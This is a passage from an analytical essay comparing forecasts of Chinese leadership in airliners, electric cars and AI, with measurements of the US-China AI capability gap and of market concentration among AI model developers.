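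The certification barrier was also predictable. A driver who buys an unfamiliar car takes a fairly small risk, but an airline can't fly an aircraft without regulators' approval and needs to know that parts and repairs will be available for decades. A new manufacturer can't earn a reputation for that support until its aircraft are in service, and airlines hesitate to buy them until it has one. These barriers explain COMAC's low sales abroad better than its shortfall at home, where airlines are waiting for approved aircraft they have already ordered.

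China has a huge home market for airliners as well as electric cars, so market size alone probably doesn't explain its success in electric cars, though people often credit it. Bombardier and Embraer came from countries with much smaller markets and sold to American airlines. A large market seems to have helped in cars because factories could make more to meet extra demand, whereas extra demand for the C919 has mainly lengthened the waiting list.

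Far more Chinese companies competed in electric cars than in large airliners. By 2015 China's official list of approved new energy models included products from 123 passenger-car makers, and the country had more than 200 battery makers. Carmakers were still competing in November 2026, when Leapmotor delivered 111,823 vehicles, Xpeng 60,041 and the phone maker Xiaomi more than 50,000, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's NEV makers report strong retail sales in November*. If one carmaker chose a bad design, others could still succeed, whereas China's hopes for large airliners rest on one company.

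A forecaster could have counted these firms in 2012 but would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion. Howell and colleagues saw the car industry's fragmentation as a weakness, because small companies could not afford enough research, and the State Council warned against blind investment in duplicate factories. Their worry was reasonable, since large firms also have the advantage in research in Klepper's account of tyres and televisions. Competition is also not essential in every industry. Embraer succeeded as Brazil's only maker of regional jets, and developing a large airliner costs so much that few countries could support two companies.

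COMAC's dependence on foreign engines was public knowledge long before the first delivery, but nobody could know whether or when the American government would restrict their supply. Chinese carmakers faced much less of this risk with batteries, because the State Council had made domestic battery production a priority in 2012 and Chinese companies came to dominate it.

With this information, someone in 2012 could have correctly ranked electric cars above large airliners as a prospect for Chinese leadership. Predicting when China would lead would have been much harder. China had planned to make 500,000 electric vehicles by 2011, but it made only 379,000 in 2015.

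## Which country leads in AI, as forecast since 2017 and as measured

In July 2017, China's State Council set out a national AI plan with goals for 2020, 2025 and 2030. By 2020, the country's AI technology and applications were to match the world's most advanced overall. By 2025, some of them were to lead the world, and by 2030 China was to lead in AI theory, technology and applications and be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also aimed for the core AI industry to reach 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030.

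The targets for electric cars were mostly quantities. The AI plan also set a rank to reach by a given date, so it can be scored as a forecast of leadership.

### Forecasts that China would take the lead

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, gave much the same timetable at a conference in Washington in November 2017, saying that China would catch up with the United States by 2020, be better by 2025 and dominate the industries of AI by 2030. He was partly restating the Chinese plan, and he wanted the American government to respond with a strategy of its own, as the Fifth Generation forecast had urged in 1983.

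By 2020 China was arguably level with the United States in face recognition, but it was behind in language models, which turned out to matter more. The American company OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, and Huawei announced a Chinese model of similar size the following April.

Schmidt's second date has also passed. According to Epoch AI, a research group that combines the results of many tests into one score, the most capable general-purpose models at each date since 2023 have all come from the United States. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 on Epoch AI's scale, and the leading Chinese models scored about 145.

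The Chinese plan did better in 2025 because its goal was easier to meet. Only some technologies or applications had to lead the world, and there were many candidates. The Next Web (2026), summarising Stanford University's AI Index, reports that Chinese researchers produced 23.2% of the world's AI publications and Chinese entities filed 69.7% of its AI patents. China also installed nearly nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. American organisations still produced more notable models, 50 to China's 30. According to official figures, China's core AI industry passed 400 billion yuan well before 2025, but the government also decides what that industry includes.

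Chatbots may be an unfair measure of China's 2017 plan. Chan, who testified to a congressional committee in April 2026, said that Chinese policymakers aren't trying to build human-level general intelligence. He described the plan as a way to get AI into factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. If he is right, anyone assessing the 2030 goal will have to consider how widely China uses AI as well as who has the best model.

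Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who became an investor in Chinese start-ups, made the argument that comes closest to a stage model. In his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, he wrote that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, was the great discovery, and that AI had since moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation. He argued that the country with the best researchers leads in the first age, while leading in the second takes plenty of data, determined entrepreneurs, competent engineers and a helpful government. Lee thought this favoured China.

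He also estimated the balance between the two countries in self-driving cars and other autonomous machines. He gave the United States an advantage of 90 to 10 in 2018 and expected an even balance within five years. He didn't specify a unit of measurement, so nobody can say whether the balance in 2023 was 50 to 50 or 70 to 30.

A bigger problem is that Lee got the stage wrong. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, but much of the research that turned it into ChatGPT was still to come. Lee allowed that another breakthrough as large as deep learning could upset his forecast, but he expected such breakthroughs to be decades apart. Agarwal and Gort's stages are similarly hard to recognise while they last. Lee was more accurate about the strengths of Chinese companies, which have been very quick to build on methods that others discovered.

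### A forecast that censorship would hold China back

Other forecasters underestimated China. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the economist Xu Chenggang argued that censorship would keep Chinese models well short of it. The concern was reasonable, because censorship limits the writing that models learn from, and a company that fears punishment for a wrong answer has less reason to experiment.

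Censorship changed some of the answers given by Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, but did not stop it from learning science or programming. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model in November 2025. When asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, it agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, compared with 7% in English. It also answered 84% of a set of very hard science questions correctly, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 87%.

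Kimi K2 Thinking scores 19 points higher on Epoch AI's scale than the original March 2023 version of GPT-4, which was better than the original ChatGPT. Xu's forecast was therefore wrong about the ChatGPT of that time. If he meant that Chinese models would always trail the current version, they still do, and the dispute is over whether a lag of a few months counts as "well short".

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result |
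|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese plan: level with the world's best overall | 2017 | 2020 | Missed in language models, arguably met in some applications |
| Schmidt: China level with the United States | 2017 | 2020 | Same |
| Chinese plan: some technologies or applications lead the world | 2017 | 2025 | Met, but an easy target |
| Schmidt: China better than the United States | 2017 | 2025 | Wrong for the best models |
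| Lee: even balance in autonomous machines | 2018 | 2023 | Too vague to score |
| Xu: Chinese models well short of ChatGPT | After November 2022 | None | Wrong about the original ChatGPT |

The persistence forecast, that the United States would still have the best models, was right in both 2020 and 2025.

### How to measure a gap in months

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks for testing models. Epoch AI points out that most benchmarks stop being useful within one to three years, because the best models get nearly everything right. It therefore combines many benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that each model has a single level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, and estimates the levels that best explain all the results together. This puts two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark.

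The capability gap is the time between a Chinese model's release and the release of the first equally good American model. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released on 1 December 2025, scored 144.6. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached that score at the end of March, so the gap was eight months. Epoch AI found that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from four to 14.

The gap grows every day until a Chinese company releases a better model, then drops suddenly. A forecaster who measures it on the day of a big Chinese release will find it unusually small.

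CAISI uses a similar method. In its model, the chance that an AI system solves a task is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *d*)))

where *a* is the system's ability and *d* is the task's difficulty. CAISI stretches the scale so that 200 extra points triple the odds of success. On 1 May 2026, CAISI published scores of 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 12.5, so on a task where DeepSeek has an even chance, GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was roughly eight months old.

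DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of only two months. The two estimates differ because they come from different tests. On three mathematics contests, DeepSeek's model scored between 96% and 97% and GPT-5.5 between 96% and 100%, so close to the maximum that almost no gap could show. DeepSeek's model scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of translating programs between programming languages, and 46% to 79% on a partly private set of abstract puzzles.

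CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure more trustworthy than a company's selection of its own best scores, even though a government agency might want to find its country ahead. Developers also could not easily have trained their models on two of the nine benchmarks.

### Why 2.7% and eight months can both be right

About two weeks before CAISI's report, Stanford's AI Index put the American lead at 2.7%. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and choose the better one. Fortune (2026) reports that in March 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 led the Chinese model Dola-Seed 2.0 by 39 points. In May 2023 the American lead had been more than 300 points.

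Arena scores work like chess ratings, so only the difference between two of them has a meaning. With a lead of *D* points, a model should win a share of comparisons equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A model with a 39-point lead on Arena would be preferred 56% of the time, and one with a 300-point lead 85% of the time. The Chinese models had clearly improved a great deal. But the 2.7% gap means very little, because it is 39 points divided by a score of about 1,450, and that score depends on where the scale starts. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would widen it to almost 9%, without changing how often people prefer each model.

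A gap of a few percent on the ECI can amount to months of progress. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 9.4 points, or 6%, below Gemini 3 Pro, the American leader at the time. Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the frontier takes eight months to rise 9.4 points, which agrees with the direct comparison above.

Arena voters ask many questions that any good model can answer, and their votes on those questions can't show which country's models are better at hard tasks. A forecast that China will "close the gap" should specify the test as well as the date.

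### Kimi K3 and the claim that China had caught up

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It was an open-weight model, meaning that anyone would be able to download and run it, and by far the largest of its kind. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared the next day that America's commanding lead was gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

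David Sacks, a technology adviser to the White House, warned that the United States could lose the AI race. He was also arguing for light regulation at the time, and the warning helped his case, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

Within days of the release, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) compared several measures in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* The table adds results from others.

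| Test | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|
| Moonshot's own choice of 35 benchmarks | Beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12 |
| Arena, building web pages | First |
| Artificial Analysis index | Third, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| Private test of office work | Second |
| ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
| British and American security test | 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for top American models |

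The office test is the best evidence for the enthusiasts. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that the tasks are entirely private, so Moonshot could not have trained Kimi K3 on them. The model scored 1,543, and Claude Fable 5 scored 1,574. However, Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, although Axios had described it as 40% cheaper.

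On the security test, by contrast, Kimi K3 was well behind its US rivals. The UK and US governments' testing bodies published the test a week after the release, as *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One of its benchmarks measures whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The overall scores come from Shen (2026), *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Kimi K3 also trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on advanced mathematics.

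Scaling01 preferred the ECI to the Artificial Analysis index because the index's maintainers choose its tests and weights by hand, and more than half the weight went to short programming jobs and other tasks that models do step by step. That criticism seems fair, but the ECI estimate was also provisional, with a score of 155.5 and a 90% range from 153.9 to 158.2. A gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months would be smaller than usual but within the range Epoch AI had previously recorded.

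Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, took a middle view, suggesting that the gap had fallen from six to nine months, a debated figure, to perhaps three to five.

About a week before Kimi K3's release, the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier", according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Taken strictly, this was correct, because Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were still better overall than Kimi K3, but anyone who took it to mean that Chinese labs would remain far behind was wrong.

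The State of AI Report, an annual review, predicted that a Chinese model would take the lead on a major leaderboard by October 2026. Kimi K3 came first in Arena's web page ranking and third in the Artificial Analysis index. Whether the forecast was right depends on whether its wording requires first place overall or in just one category.

### Models that the public can't use

All these comparisons depend on release dates, and companies often have better models than the ones they sell. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave access only to selected partners. Its own staff had been using a version since 24 February. Scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public on 9 June, scored 160.

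Mythos did not change Kimi K3's gap as usually measured, because that gap is counted from when an American model was first as good as Kimi K3. That was early 2026, whatever else Anthropic had in its laboratory. Unreleased models matter when estimating how long China will take to reach today's American level.

If a Chinese company released a model as good as Mythos on 7 March 2027, the gap would be nine months counting from Fable 5, eleven from the announcement of Mythos and more than twelve from Mythos's first use inside Anthropic. The longest gap is probably the most relevant to a government worried about what a rival's laboratories can do, and the shortest to a company choosing which model to buy.

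Chinese companies may hold models back too, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between released models. Scaling01 thought American companies tested their models for longer before release, so release dates might understate their lead by about a month.

### From 3% to 18 points

Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service, tracks the AI gap between the US and China as a percentage. ChinaTechNews reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that the gap fell from 9% in May to a record low of 6% in June. It fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University told China Daily that China had been two to three years behind before DeepSeek's breakthrough and was now two to three months behind.

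Zhang's earlier figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, which after 2023 never exceeded 14 months. Others in the same article were more cautious. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, said Chinese models were weaker at difficult reasoning and at using software tools.

On 27 October Artificial Analysis released a new version of its index with harder tasks, in which tests with private questions or answers made up 60% of the score. The gap between the leading model and the best open-weight model widened from 3 points to 12 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), an apparent reversal of the trend, although the models themselves had not changed. The new tests measured abilities that the old ones had mostly missed, including those Yu had mentioned.

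The American lead then grew on the same version of the index, so this change was real. By 8 December the best American score had risen from 58 to 65 and the best Chinese score from 46 to 47. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reports that the top ten models were all American. A Chinese model had ranked fifth in January.

| When | Measure | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Artificial Analysis index, old version | 4 points |
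| March | Arena | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | About 8 months |
| June | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| July | ECI, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| September | Bloomberg Intelligence | About 3% |
| October | Artificial Analysis index, new version | 12 points |
| December | Artificial Analysis index, new version | 18 points |

In late November, Ahmed (2026) forecast in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that Chinese models might fall behind by up to nine months, only slightly more than the gap CAISI had found in May.

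The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking. In July it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The most recent estimate in months, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, reports that the gap has broadly held. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, and on three simulated computer networks it did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, from June.

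If the leader speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the gap in points grows. When the frontier improves by 14 ECI points a year, a follower five months behind is about 6 points short. If the frontier speeds up to 28 points a year and the follower stays five months behind, it is nearly 12 points short. Something like this may have happened in the autumn, though hacking is only one skill and the Artificial Analysis index covers many.

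### Fast following without overtaking

Chinese companies have closely followed the fast-moving American frontier for several years. This counts as catch-up in capability, and the forecasters who thought China could not manage it were wrong. By the ECI, no Chinese model has ever passed the American leader, so this isn't leapfrogging. Abramovitz's version of catch-up theory fits the record best, since it predicts fast gains by a capable follower but not a change of leader.

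The AI Index says that American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's finding, because a model can lead one ranking and still be months behind on the ECI, which covers a broad set of tests.

A small gap also doesn't show that the follower could lead if the leader slowed down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) distinguishes what Chinese labs can do by themselves from what they gain through American models and chips. The larger that gain, the less useful a lag of a few months is for judging China's chances of taking the lead.

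China's position in the market is stronger. In the 30 days to early October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. In July, Brookings, an American think tank, likened the spread of cheap Chinese models to China's earlier gains in cars and consumer electronics. The comparison may hold for cheap everyday use, as the product cycle would suggest, but it is no reason to expect the best model to be Chinese.

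Even China's price advantage is uncertain. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index and cost $1.01 per task. MiniMax-M4, the best Chinese model, scored 47 and cost $1.74 per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *MiniMax-M4*.

### Forecasts to score in 2027 and 2030

Several forecasts of Chinese progress are for dates that have not arrived or ranges that are still open. The forecasts by scaling01 extend the trends of July 2026 and give ranges, which makes them unusually easy to score.

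| Forecast | Central date | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot reaches an ECI of 161, the estimate for Mythos Preview | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
| Z.ai, another Chinese company, reaches 161 | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |
| The Chinese frontier as a whole reaches 161 | 7 March 2027 | 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027 |
| Moonshot passes Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index | February 2027 | None given |
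| Chinese models pass American ones on that index | Late 2027 | None given |
| Chinese plan: China leads in AI overall | 2030 | None given |
| Schmidt: China dominates the industries of AI | 2030 | None given |

The first three rows are slightly inconsistent, because a country reaches a score as soon as one of its companies does. The first two rows are based on individual companies that had been improving unusually fast, while the third is based on the slower national trend. If a Chinese model reached 161 in any of these periods, China would still be behind the United States, because the model would only match an American one from the previous spring.

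The two rows about the Artificial Analysis index do predict overtaking, but scaling01 offered them to show where the index's trends would lead if they continued, without endorsing them. Extrapolating the ECI the same way gave no date at which China would pass the United States. The two forecasts will also be hard to score because the index changed in October. On the new version, Moonshot would have to gain nearly 20 points on Anthropic by February.

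Ahmed's figure of nine months has no deadline, and the 2030 forecasts leave "leading" and "dominating" undefined. A fair test of them would fix the measures now, such as the top ECI score for capability and the share of worldwide AI revenue for the market. The persistence forecast for 2030 is that American companies will be ahead on both.

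## Which firms lead in AI and whether their number is shrinking

American companies have made the most capable models since 2023. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each held first place in that time, and other companies are trying to join them. The industry life cycle model predicts a shakeout in such a market, in which early entrants and firms from related businesses are the most likely to survive.

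### Where AI stands in the life cycle

Karim Lakhani, a Harvard business professor, applies this theory to AI in a blog post quoted by the investment firm Marcellus. He thinks AI is still in the phase when many firms enter, as car-making was in the 1900s. He also thinks the design is unsettled, because nobody knows whether the transformer will become the standard or be one of several designs. 봉, in *AI 산업의 발전 단계에 대한 진단과 함의*, likewise sees many signs that no standard design has taken hold.

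Lakhani also compares the present to 1926, when he says the car industry had hundreds of firms and nobody could see the shakeout coming. But the shakeout had begun in about 1909. The choice of year matters because most of the exits were still to come in 1905, and most had happened by 1926.

OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 only in 2020. Earlier industries reached their peak number of firms anywhere from a few years to several decades after launch, so we can't tell from AI's age whether its number of firms is shrinking yet. AI prices have fallen rapidly, which suggests an early shakeout if AI resembles the few industries that Jovanovic and Tse studied.

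### How many companies make their own models

Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, names the main developers in the United States and China. The table groups them by whether they had an established business before building language models. It also includes two developers from other countries: LG, which appears in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Mistral, which the investor Gil lists in *AI Market Clarity* (2025).

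| Country | Established companies | New firms |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Google, Meta, Amazon, Nvidia | OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI |
| China | Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, Xiaomi, Meituan | DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, StepFun, Baichuan, MiniMax |
| Elsewhere | LG (South Korea) | Mistral (France) |

That makes 24 developers, 14 of them established companies and 10 new firms. The list is incomplete, since Gul counts dozens in China, and many of the 24 are well behind the best. Gul thinks only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing at the frontier. Meta may have joined them in October 2026, when it released Muse Wonder. *Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) describes it as Meta's first frontier model.

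Far more companies can now train models at a scale that was once exceptional. GPT-4, released in March 2023, was the first model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. By June 2025, Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* listed over 30. The first model above 10^26 operations came in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 of those by early 2027. In both cases, roughly two years separate the first model from the thirtieth. But these thresholds are fixed, and by the time the thirtieth model passes one, the leaders are training models with more computation.

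*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) instead measured how far developers were from the current leader. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the number of developers within 100 points of the leader on Arena grew by a factor of 2.4. People still prefer the leader's answer 64% of the time when the gap is 100 points. The number within 200 points grew by a factor of only 1.4, so much of the growth in the closer group came from developers who were already fairly close and moved closer. Arena also understates differences on hard tasks, as the comparison between countries showed.

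Stanford HAI disagrees and says the frontier is increasingly concentrated in a few organisations. Its count of notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of the 95. Some of the fall may be an artefact of how the count is made, because Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand and keep adding older ones. A company can also release fewer models without leaving the industry.

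These findings are compatible because more companies can make a good model now than in 2023, but the group that makes the best ones has stayed very small.

### Established companies and firms founded by former staff

Most of the firms that came to lead television were already large radio makers when it began. The pattern in AI looks less clear. Google had the researchers, data centres and customers, and it is one of the leaders, but Amazon and Meta had much the same advantages and spent years behind two start-ups. Among the 15 companies on Stanford HAI's list for 2025, the seven new firms released 43 notable models and the eight established ones released 37.

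Anthropic fits Klepper's account of spin-offs well. Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, much as former Fairchild employees founded Intel. Mistral's founders came from Google and Meta. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and its former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Gil named both companies in 2025 as newer entrants that might find innovative approaches, but neither is on Gul's list of November 2026.

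A forecaster who had read Klepper in 2020 would have correctly watched people leaving OpenAI and Google, but there were many of them, and most did not reach the frontier. Money is also part of the explanation, as it was in Detroit, because investors give former leaders of a famous laboratory more than other founders can raise.

The two start-ups at the frontier, OpenAI and Anthropic, were founded in 2015 and 2021, and all ten new firms in the table were founded by 2023. The latest additions, Xiaomi and Meituan, are established companies that moved into AI. The absence of younger start-ups may be an early sign of a shakeout, since entry usually falls before the number of firms does. It may also just reflect how long it takes to build a competitive model. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and hardly anyone outside the industry had heard of it before 2025, so a firm founded in 2025 might not be noticed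 until 2027.

### Exits that leave the company standing

Several American start-ups stopped competing in 2024 without closing. Typically, a larger firm hired the leading researchers and licensed the technology, and the start-up carried on without them. Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff, and Amazon hired Adept's founders. In August, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal with Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Noam Shazeer, who had left Google to co-found Character.AI, returned. Siegler (2026), in *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*, calls such deals "hackquisitions" and says Google's was by far the largest up to then.

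Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued the company, saying their teenage children had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its service. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company had more than $50 million in debt and also blamed high development costs. Disney agreed to pay $20 million to license Character.AI's intellectual property. Siegler notes that a month earlier Disney had hired the previous chief executive, who brought many of the technical staff with him.

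Character.AI's bankruptcy should not be counted as the start of a shakeout, because the company had largely stopped competing to build the best models in 2024, when its founders went to Google and it began to rely more on other developers' models. The business that failed in 2026 was a consumer service with unusual legal problems. A count of exits should therefore record when a company stops training competitive models of its own, which may be years before it closes.

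The number of Chinese start-ups competing to lead in AI has also fallen, though few have disappeared. *How DeepSeek erased Silicon Valley's AI lead* (Gordon, 2025) describes successive groups that attracted attention: first SenseTime and Megvii, which worked on image recognition, then the "AI tigers" Baichuan, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), then six companies from Hangzhou, including DeepSeek. Kai-Fu Lee's start-up, 01.AI, gave up training the largest models in 2025 and began building products on DeepSeek's models.

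AI developers that were overshadowed have sometimes recovered. According to Gordon, DeepSeek had eclipsed Moonshot by March 2025, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the strongest Chinese model in July 2026. SenseTime and Baichuan also still make models. In the industries Klepper studied, a firm that fell behind usually left for good, whereas an AI developer can apparently fall behind for a year and return, as Meta also did.

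### Three American leaders and a changing Chinese cast

Gul contrasts America's few champions with a Chinese "swarm". Xiaomi, best known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025, and within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that passed through OpenRouter. Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained LongCat 2.0 entirely on Chinese chips and released it in June 2026. By the end of the month, it was among OpenRouter's three most used models. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, and Z.ai out of Tsinghua University.

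Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the American leaders on every measure, but that different companies will beat them at different things, as ByteDance arguably has in video. This is plausible, and it resembles the Chinese electric car industry, where one maker's mistake did little harm to the country's chances. But use on OpenRouter is weak evidence of capability, because a cheap or free model can rise quickly there without being among the best.

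Open-weight models keep the cost of entry low because a newcomer can start from a published model. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, but American companies have returned to making them. Three days after Muse Wonder, Meta published the weights of another model, Muse Spark Open. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were closed and the next four were open. This resembles Gul's contrast, with a few companies at the top and a larger group just below.

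### Market shares, prices and training costs

Economists often measure concentration with an index that sums the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal-sized firms score 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, calculated the index for companies that sell access to language models, using proxies for their market shares.

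| First quarter of | Concentration index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3,215 | 3.1 |
| 2025 | 2,290 | 4.4 |
| 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 |

OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34% over the three years, and the top four companies' combined share fell from about 95% to 81%. Du concludes that the market is now "moderately concentrated", but that label depends on setting the threshold for high concentration at 2,500 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. The 2023 US merger guidelines set it at 1,800, and by that standard the market would still be highly concentrated. Most of the fall in the index came early, with a drop of 1,343 points in the first year and 204 in the last.

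Raman and colleagues found a similar spread on OpenRouter, where the effective number of equal-sized developers rose 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. OpenRouter's customers are the most willing to switch developers, so this probably overstates the change in the whole market.

Du describes the falling share of the top four as consistent with Klepper. The decline fits the rush of entry in Klepper's account but doesn't test whether a shakeout follows.

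Prices have fallen very fast for cheap models. GPT-3 cost $60 per million tokens (fragments of words) in 2020, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a better model, cost $0.10 in early 2025. Du estimates that the price of cheap models halves about every 13 months, but finds no steady decline for the most expensive ones. The makers of the expensive models introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and charged far more for them.

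Training costs also vary widely, from $5.4 million for DeepSeek-V3 to $340 million for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, according to Du. DeepSeek paid about as much per unit of computing but used less than a hundredth as many operations. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run, not earlier experiments, and GPT-4.5 was a far larger model. Staying at the frontier costs much more than any single run. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026).

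### Models that lose their customers in months

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed 358 model versions on OpenRouter. A version's quality doesn't change after release, so any loss of business must be due to the other models on sale. A typical frontier version had lost half its share of revenue 12 weeks after its launch period and about 96% after a year. Newer versions from rival companies took four-fifths of the lost share.

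Customers were leaving individual model versions, which companies constantly replace, so a company could lose most of a model's customers in the spring and win them back with a new model in the summer. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the capability a developer carries forward into its next models loses value at a rate equivalent to 39–50% a year, much more slowly than any one version does. The total market was also growing about twelvefold a year, so a typical version still on sale after a year earned roughly as much as before.

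How quickly a frontier version lost share varied by task. In programming, it lost half its share in nine weeks. In role-play that took seven months, and in translation its share did not decline. Raman and colleagues also found some lasting differences between developers, such as Cohere's relative strength in creative writing, though these have shrunk recently. Small laser makers survived for decades by serving separate uses. Small AI developers might do the same, but programming makes up half of OpenRouter's classified traffic, and success there depends heavily on having the newest model.

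### Why only a few developers may survive

Rising costs are the main reason to expect a shakeout, because the companies with the most customers can spread those costs most widely, as in Klepper's account of tyres and televisions. A newcomer can get close to the frontier cheaply with a model like DeepSeek's, but it must then pay for another model within months or lose its customers.

Large developers can also discourage rivals from entering the market. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) analyses two ways an incumbent could do this: making its model less open or keeping its price low. Either can keep a rival out, but only making the model less open also lets the incumbent charge a monopoly price afterwards. This result is theoretical, and no single company could now keep rivals out by closing its own model because so many other open-weight models exist.

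A financial crash would probably speed up any shakeout. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with American railways. Allyn (2026), in *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*, reports critics' concern that a deliberate slowdown might also consolidate the power of the leading laboratories, just as others were catching up. The effect would depend on the rules, since a slowdown that applied only to the leaders would give followers time to close the gap.

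The survivors might not be today's leaders. A business professor predicted in Fortune (2025) that OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have "finite lives as standalone providers" unless they found business models that Amazon, Microsoft and Google could not easily copy. Both start-ups also mostly rent their computing power from cloud providers, including all three of those companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. The professor's forecast fits the life cycle model's prediction that firms with experience in a related industry are more likely to survive, with cloud companies in the place of radio makers. Both start-ups were still independent in late 2026, but the professor gave no date for the forecast to come true.

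### Why the leaders may keep changing

In *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur expect the frontier to stay competitive because new methods spread quickly between laboratories, the best models perform alike, and customers can switch easily. Competition should then push the price of a token down towards the cost of producing it. They calculate that, at a 5% profit margin, the industry would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover an expected investment of $4–8 trillion over five years. They conclude that developers will try to profit from products that are harder to leave, such as software agents that learn how a company works.

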